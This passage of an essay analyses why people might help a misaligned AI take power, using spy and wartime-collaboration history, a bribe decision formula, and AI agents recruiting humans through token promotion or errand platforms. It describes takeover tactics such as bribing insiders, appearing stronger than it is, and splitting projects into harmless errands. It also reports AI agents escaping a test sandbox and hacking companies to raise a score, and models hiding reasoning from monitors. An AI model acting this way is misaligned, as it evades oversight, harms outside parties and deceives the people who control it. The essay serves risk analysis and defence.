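| Winning someone's favour | 7% | 9% | 10% |

Each column of the table describes different people, so the table doesn't show greedy spies becoming loyal ones. Herbig attributes the rise in divided loyalties partly to easier travel and communication, and to more people with foreign ties holding sensitive jobs. The 2017 report also included more kinds of offence, such as leaks and breaches of export controls. An earlier PERSEREC report found a sharper reversal. According to The Washington Times (2008), loyalty or ideology was the main motive for 17 of the 37 people known to have spied since 1990, and money for only 10. In the 2017 report, which had more cases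 and the wider definition, the count was 24 for loyalty or ideology and 25 for money.

Most people who spied for money made little. Among spies who began after 1990 and whose payments are known, 68% received nothing. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies were caught before they could hand anything over, and about a quarter had acted from ideology or divided loyalties and didn't want payment. Only four people in the database became millionaires by spying. Many tried anyway, which suggests that a badly informed hope of reward can be enough to make people take enormous risks.

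Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman born in Taiwan, passed American military secrets to China. Herbig lists Kuo's motives in order of importance: money, divided loyalties to China, and thrills. The list doesn't give the order in which they appeared, so it doesn't show that money led to loyalty.

The case of James Fondren, one of Kuo's sources, shows more clearly how small paid favours can grow. Fondren, a retired Air Force officer with a struggling consulting business, began writing opinion papers for a contact of Kuo's at $800 to $1,500 each. He then returned to a government job with access to secrets, and some of his later papers contained classified material. There is no sign that he came to care about China's aims.

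The closest case to a conversion is Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for many years. He wanted money, but he also grew attached to his Russian handlers. In letters from 2000 he complained bitterly about their silence and called himself "inveterately loyal". He may have exaggerated, since he depended on them for payment and protection and had good reason to flatter them. Even taken at face value, the letters show devotion to a few people he wrote to much more clearly than devotion to Russia's goals.

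Intelligence services deliberately encourage such attachments. A recruiter may start with a small favour, which makes the target feel obliged to return it, and a good handler then offers reassurance as well as payment. Afterwards, spies with very different motives tend to say that they were only helping someone. It is more comfortable to see oneself as a helper than as a traitor, so a spy's later claim of loyalty is weak evidence of what he felt when he began. The database also leaves out spies who were never caught, and loyal spies may have been better or worse than others at hiding.

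### Winners who needed their helpers

Opportunists were very useful to the winners in these cases, often more so than believers. Germany's leaders had admirers all over occupied Europe, but they generally preferred to work with traditional elites who could keep order and whom the public would obey. According to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, they showed little interest in extremist collaborators as long as those elites cooperated. In France, committed collaborationists entered the government only in December 1943, when the more pragmatic supporters were drifting away.

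Being useful to a new power didn't guarantee good terms. Vichy offered Germany its economy, its police and Pétain's popularity, hoping to become a junior partner in a German Europe. Hitler never intended to accept France as a partner, but he encouraged the hope because it kept Vichy making concessions. Vichy had less and less to bargain with as the war went on.

Someone tempted to help a powerful AI would know much less than these people did. French contractors could see who was paying them, and German officials could see which government they were joining. Both could guess roughly what human rulers want and how they treat people who have helped them. A misaligned AI might hide its aims, or even that it was the one asking for help.

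The victors also still needed people. The Nazi government couldn't run schools without teachers, and Moscow couldn't quickly replace a well-placed source, so both had some reason to keep their helpers content after the first favour. An AI that could soon do its helpers' work itself would have less reason to, so history is a poor guide to whether people would benefit from siding with one. It is more useful for predicting whether they would do so anyway, since many who joined a winner had only a vague idea of what they would get.

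## Whether self-interest would carry over to a misaligned AI

People who joined a rising power in the past could usually see that they were doing so. An engineer at an AI company might one day face an equally open choice if a misaligned AI offered her something in return for her help. She might also help such an AI for years without realizing she had a choice, because she believed it was safe and knew that its success was good for her shares. A stake in the company would discourage her from openly betraying the company, but it could also make her slow to notice that something was wrong with the model.

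### When helping a misaligned AI would pay

Imagine that a company's model has slipped out of its controls and the developers are trying to shut it down. It asks an engineer for access to more computers and promises her a fortune. She cares only about her own gain, and she assumes that her help won't change who wins. Her decision then depends on six things:

- p, the chance that the AI prevails
- r, the chance that it then pays its helpers
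- B, the reward it has promised
- n, what people who didn't help get if the AI wins
- S, her stake in the company, which she keeps if humans prevail and she has stayed loyal
- c, the penalty for a failed betrayal, such as prison (in the earlier formula for motives, c stood for something else)

If she refuses, she gets n if the AI wins and S if it loses. If she helps, she gets B if the AI wins and pays, n if it wins and doesn't pay, and −c if it loses. Helping therefore pays if

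p × r × (B − n) > (1 − p) × (S + c)

The left side is her expected gain from having helped a winner, and the right side is her expected loss from having helped a loser.

If p is 0.6, B is 20, n is 0, and S and c are each 5, with dollar amounts in millions, the right side is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the left side is 12 × r. Helping then pays only if r is above one third. For an engineer with the same prospects but no shares, S is zero and the right side falls to 2, so helping pays if r is above one sixth.

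A stake in the company deters betrayal. By this reasoning, a contractor with no shares would be cheaper to bribe than an employee with large holdings in Anthropic, even though the employee might seem easier to tempt because they have already shown an interest in money.

The deterrent is weaker if the engineer would keep her stake after the AI won. If the AI let its helpers keep their shares and confiscated everyone else's, the reward would effectively be 25 instead of 20, and r would only have to exceed about 27%. If everyone kept their shares whoever won, she would still risk losing hers in a failed betrayal, but she would have less financial reason to stop the AI from winning.

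Whether helping the AI is worthwhile depends a lot on how likely it seems to win. With the other figures unchanged, the table shows the chance of payment needed to make helping worthwhile.

| Chance that the AI wins | Engineer with $5 million in shares | Engineer with no shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No promise is good enough | No promise is good enough |
| 40% | Above 75% | Above 38% |
| 60% | Above 33% | Above 17% |
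| 80% | Above 13% | Above 6% |
| 90% | Above 6% | Above 3% |

People might help an AI that looked almost certain to win even if they strongly doubted its promises, much as Germans rushed to join the Nazi Party once its power was secure. A misaligned AI would therefore benefit from looking stronger than it was.

The engineer would also have to guess how the AI would treat everyone else. If it would leave ordinary people nearly as well off as its helpers, with n at 15, even a guaranteed reward wouldn't make helping worth the risk. If it would do terrible things to anyone who hadn't helped, with n at −100, a 6% chance of reward would be enough to make helping worthwhile, but she would be doing it mostly out of fear.

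Most people would be too horrified by the request to make this calculation. But the AI might need only one helper. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) points out that frontier companies attract very ambitious people, and that a small fraction of them might compromise security for extreme personal gain.

Suppose that fraction is one in a thousand, which is only a guess. A company the size of Anthropic, with 5,300 employees, would have a 99.5% chance of employing at least one such person. If only 200 people had the access the AI needed, the chance would fall to about 18%. Requiring two people to approve each sensitive action would reduce the danger much further, because both would have to be willing.

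### Why an AI's promise is hard to enforce

An employee can sue a company that breaks a promise to her, but an AI that had taken power could ignore the courts, and nobody else could force it to keep its promises.

People who want to make deals with AIs face the same problem in reverse, but they have some remedies. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying possibly misaligned AIs to help make later AIs safe. The payment would go to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests. A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Escrow wouldn't protect a human who had helped an AI gain power, because the AI could empty the account.

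*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* treats each side's credibility as a factor that multiplies the value of a deal, so a larger offer can make up for some doubt but not for a promise with no credibility. The same is true of the engineer's decision. If the AI doubled its offer to $40 million, she would need only a one-in-six chance of payment instead of one in three, but no offer would be large enough if she was sure it wouldn't pay.

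The same essay argues that people underrate how hard it is for AIs to promise anything that humans can't check soon. If an AI sold evidence of its own misalignment, the buyer could examine it at once. A promised reward after a takeover is close to the worst case, because the helper would learn whether the AI would keep its promise only when she could no longer change sides.

She might not even know which AI had made the promise. Thousands of copies of a model may be running at once, and the essay notes that a model can act as if it had different goals in different contexts. The copy that recruited her might not be the system that won, and the winner might have no reason to honour a bargain it hadn't made.

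Negotiating could itself be dangerous. A commenter on the essay expected any government that took AI risk seriously to disapprove very strongly of individuals who dealt with systems known to be misaligned. Harsher laws raise c in the decision rule. If the penalty were 20 instead of 5, the engineer with shares would need a more than 83% chance of being paid.

An AI might still pay. The cost would be trivial if it controlled much of the economy, and a reputation for keeping its word could help it recruit more people, though that reputation would be valuable only as long as it needed people.

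*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how dependence on people affects AI behaviour. In the model, some copies of an AI system spend resources on helping humans, while others use all their resources to multiply. Helping slows the system's growth in normal times. But the copies share software and equipment, so one failure can disable many at once, and humans then choose which to restore. If people favour the copies that have helped them, helping gives the system some protection against such failures.

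Some invented growth rates show how this works. In a normal year, the helpful copies keep their numbers steady and the selfish ones triple. In a year with a shared failure, humans restore all the helpful copies but only one in ten of the selfish ones. The table shows the system's size after one year of each kind, as a multiple of its starting size. In the last column, the AI has learned to make repairs itself and restores nine in ten of the selfish copies.

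| Share of copies that help humans | Humans do the repairs | The AI can repair itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Half | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |

While AI systems depend on humans for repairs, the one that devotes half its copies to helping humans does best, but when the systems can repair themselves, the completely selfish one does best.

Lo and Zhao also find that helpful behaviour can disappear if people aren't accurate enough in choosing which copies to restore. Behaviour that people established by controlling the AI may fade after the controls end. The model describes which systems spread and doesn't predict what an intelligent AI would decide. A victorious AI could therefore still choose to be generous, but the model gives an ambitious engineer little reason to count on that.

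### Matthew Barnett's case for ordinary trade

Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, has debated such rewards on an online forum. One participant imagined living under an oppressive alien species that was building AI and was no better than humans at coordinating or deciding what the future should look like. The participant would probably side with the AIs, expecting a decent chance of getting something in return. They thought the aliens would probably fail to repay any help, even if the individuals involved meant well.

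The participant was explaining why an early AI might prefer to help later AIs rather than humans. An ambitious person could use the same reasoning to justify helping an AI against other people.

Barnett replied that if AIs could reward their allies in such a story, they should also be able to trade with people on Earth. The AIs could sell their labour, acquire property and rise into management. Humans could retire with enormous wealth while their influence slowly declined, and nobody would need to break the law. Barnett asked why people who expected AIs to keep bargains with their helpers also assumed that AIs would rather wipe out humans than trade with them.

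Another participant objected that, early on, an AI seeking total control would be hard to distinguish from one content with moderate power and peaceful coexistence. A ruthless AI could make attractive promises both to people who wanted peace and to people who wanted a reward. It might keep its short-term promises while human institutions could still punish it, then break the rest once it was in charge.

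Barnett's question is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure both that an AI would pay its helpers and that it would never trade peacefully. But the reply explains why years of honest trade wouldn't settle the matter.

In Barnett's peaceful future, courts and property survive, so people could expect payment, and they could become rich by holding shares without betraying anyone. During a takeover, an AI might need to promise someone payment for betraying their employer, but that promise would be less reliable because the person would have no court to turn to if the AI didn't pay.

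Barnett also expects future conflicts to be mostly between AIs, with people on each side, rather than between AIs and humanity. Another participant gave the example of an AI that escapes from OpenAI and allies itself with North Korea. If Barnett is right, an engineer might think of herself as supporting one country against another, with the AI as one of her allies. That would make people more willing to help a misaligned AI, since many who would refuse to side with an AI against humanity would take sides in a war.

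### People who already make money from AI agents

An engineer who didn't trust an AI to pay later could ask for the money first. If she expected nothing after its victory, she would need slightly more than $4 million in advance to make up for the risk in the original example, assuming she could keep it whatever happened. An AI with money of its own could therefore buy help from people who didn't trust it.

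Some people already make money through AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the developer Andy Ayrey set up with its own account on the social network X. In October 2024, the chatbot began promoting GOAT, a cryptocurrency token that someone else had created. Within weeks, the tokens in circulation were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

People who owned the token gained when Truth Terminal attracted attention, so they had a reason to spread its jokes and defend it. An outsider could easily have mistaken them for devoted followers. If the bot had urged everyone to abandon the token, owners who wanted money would have tried to sell before others did, while a follower would have joined the bot's campaign and accepted the loss.

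It is unclear whether Truth Terminal had any aims, so it is doubtful that the owners were serving them, even indirectly. Ayrey had built it and could change or stop it. The people who bought the token seem closest to ordinary speculators, with the chatbot as an unusually good advertisement.

However, the token suggests a way around the problem of enforcement. Truth Terminal never had to promise its supporters anything, because their profits came from other buyers. A misaligned AI could similarly enrich people by drawing attention to something they already owned, which would give them a reason to keep the AI running even if they didn't trust it.

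AI agents can also hire people directly. RentAHuman, a website launched in early 2026, lets them book people for in-person jobs, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. The worker wants the fee, and the agent usually acts for whoever set it up. A courier might be serving a small business, a criminal or, in principle, an agent pursuing goals of its own, and the job would look the same in each case.

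A misaligned agent that hired people this way wouldn't need anyone to make the engineer's calculation. It could divide a project into errands, each harmless by itself, and pay for them one at a time. A worker would risk no more than an afternoon's wages per errand and would have little reason to ask what it was for. The platforms could make this harder by requiring a named person to take responsibility for each agent.

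### Helping without knowing it

Unlike a courier who may know that an AI agent has hired her, employees of an AI company could serve a misaligned model without realising it, just by doing their jobs. If the model hid its aims well, the people who improved it, sold it and defended it from critics would all be helping it.

In that situation, the decision rule no longer applies, because nobody is weighing a reward against a betrayal. An engineer's shares in the company would discourage her from helping a model that had openly rebelled, but they give her a reason to want a model released if it seems only a little suspicious.

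Suppose she has $10 million in shares and has to recommend whether to release a model now or spend another six months checking it. The delay would cost her $1 million. If the company releases the model now and it turns out to be misaligned, her shares will be worthless, whereas the extra checks would find and fix the problem. If she considers only her money, an immediate release is better for her as long as the chance of misalignment is below 10%, even if a misaligned model would do a thousand times more damage to the public than to her.

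She can reach that conclusion without deceiving herself about the risk. If she also discounts the warnings by half, believing the chance is 8% when the evidence points to 16%, she will recommend release until the real chance reaches 20%. A catastrophe could hurt her in ways unrelated to her shares, which should make her more careful, but only if she takes the possibility seriously.

Some testimony suggests that people at AI companies discount risks in this way. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned in autumn 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He also criticised the optimistic assumption that problems will get fixed.

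Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson blamed the company's culture, not its employees' shares, and people without shares can also be too optimistic about their own work.

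Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a different justification. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). An engineer who believes a rival would release something worse can regard her own company's release as the safe choice. That release also raises the value of her shares, so it would be hard for her to know which reason had persuaded her.

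Dassanayake and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could exploit this kind of competitive pressure to encourage risky decisions. It could also win over employees who would never take a bribe, by persuading them that helping it was right. They would be acting in good faith, so a company that looked only for greed or disloyalty would miss them.

These warnings rest largely on laboratory studies of persuasion and on companies' general vulnerability to insider threats. When the paper appeared in 2025, models had not shown they could carry out a sophisticated manipulation campaign in the real world. The paper recommends that companies explicitly address manipulation when they argue that a model is safe to use internally.

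A more capable model may also produce warning signs that are easier to dismiss. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), researchers report that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give monitors a false cover story. Wishful thinking is easier when a strange result comes with a plausible explanation than when a failure is obvious.

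OpenAI had an obvious failure in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, its agents escaped a locked environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies to get a better score (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the break-in at one of the companies, Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

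Altman has a strong interest in OpenAI's growth, but he still acted on this warning. It was unusually hard to ignore because other companies had been victims and could say so themselves. A model that successfully hid its aims wouldn't provide such a clear reason to stop.

### What AI staff did about safety in 2026

A financial stake does not reliably make people ignore danger. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

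An early count, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The highest share was at Anthropic, whose employees were about to become extremely rich. That counts against the idea that a large stake is enough to keep people quiet. But Anthropic also tries to recruit people who worry about safety, so its staff may have been more willing to sign.

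Signing was a fairly easy way to express concern. The signers asked only for the option to slow down later. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it, so most signers weren't defying their employers. A slowdown that applied to every company would also hurt each of them less than stopping alone, and it might protect the leading companies from new competitors.

Roon of OpenAI signed too. Roon expects machines to become powerful but evidently still wants people to be able to control the pace. Mowshowitz also quotes Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whose pay presumably depends in part on finding big improvements in training. Penington used to wish these were easier to find and now partly wished they were harder.

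Coxon's resignation was much more costly. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest. Someone who had only bet on the company would have stayed until then. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. His resignation statement, which Solnit (2026) quotes in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, accused both companies of failing to act responsibly, so he was criticising a company in which he still had a stake. Solnit reports that some people suspected a publicity stunt, on the theory that frightening claims make AI look powerful. Making AI look powerful would be an odd reason for Coxon to give up his shares, though it could explain why an executive might welcome the attention.

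Coxon also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His case is good evidence that at least one person acted on a danger before it had harmed anyone at his company, instead of discounting warnings for money.

Other researchers agreed with Coxon without leaving. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly wrote that Coxon was correct. People who stay can keep their shares and still warn others about the danger, but they may also continue to build the systems they are warning about. Speaking out therefore shows that they have noticed the danger, but not that they would give up much to prevent it.

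Robinson's resignation is harder to interpret as a financial sacrifice, because he had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and probably owned some vested shares. He called for AI companies to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), which would slow OpenAI down and could reduce the value of any shares he still had.

A few resignations can't show what the other employees would do. The people who left were probably among the most worried, and each departure leaves slightly fewer people at the company who are inclined to object. Those who remain may also have reasons to be careful about what they say. Bot Mutiny relays reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure.

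OpenAI gave up some short-term gain when it delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, a decision mentioned in Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release after the model fell short in alignment tests, reportedly showing more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

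OpenAI's decision to hold back a model that deceived people and exceeded its instructions is evidence against the worry that companies will release anything profitable. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons for the decision, especially so soon after the July break-ins. The delay wasn't very long, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The tests had also found the problem, so we can learn little from the decision about what would happen with a model that passed them.

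Mills learned from more than two dozen sources that, by late November, many OpenAI and Anthropic employees feared their companies could never safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems could be solved, and several said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even when this was costly, and gave the example of a recent model whose training it had delayed to allow more security work.

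These employees plainly saw the danger even though they owned shares. It would be surprising if many of them knowingly helped a misaligned AI for a reward. Their fears are less reassuring when the misalignment is hidden, because people can worry about AI in general and still judge the model they are working on too generously.

Some employees have discussed keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and selling only products made with their help. The public would have less contact with a dangerous model, but outsiders would also have fewer chances to notice what was wrong with it. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unless the companies gave independent evaluators full access, nearly everyone able to catch a hidden problem would own shares whose value depended on the model's success.
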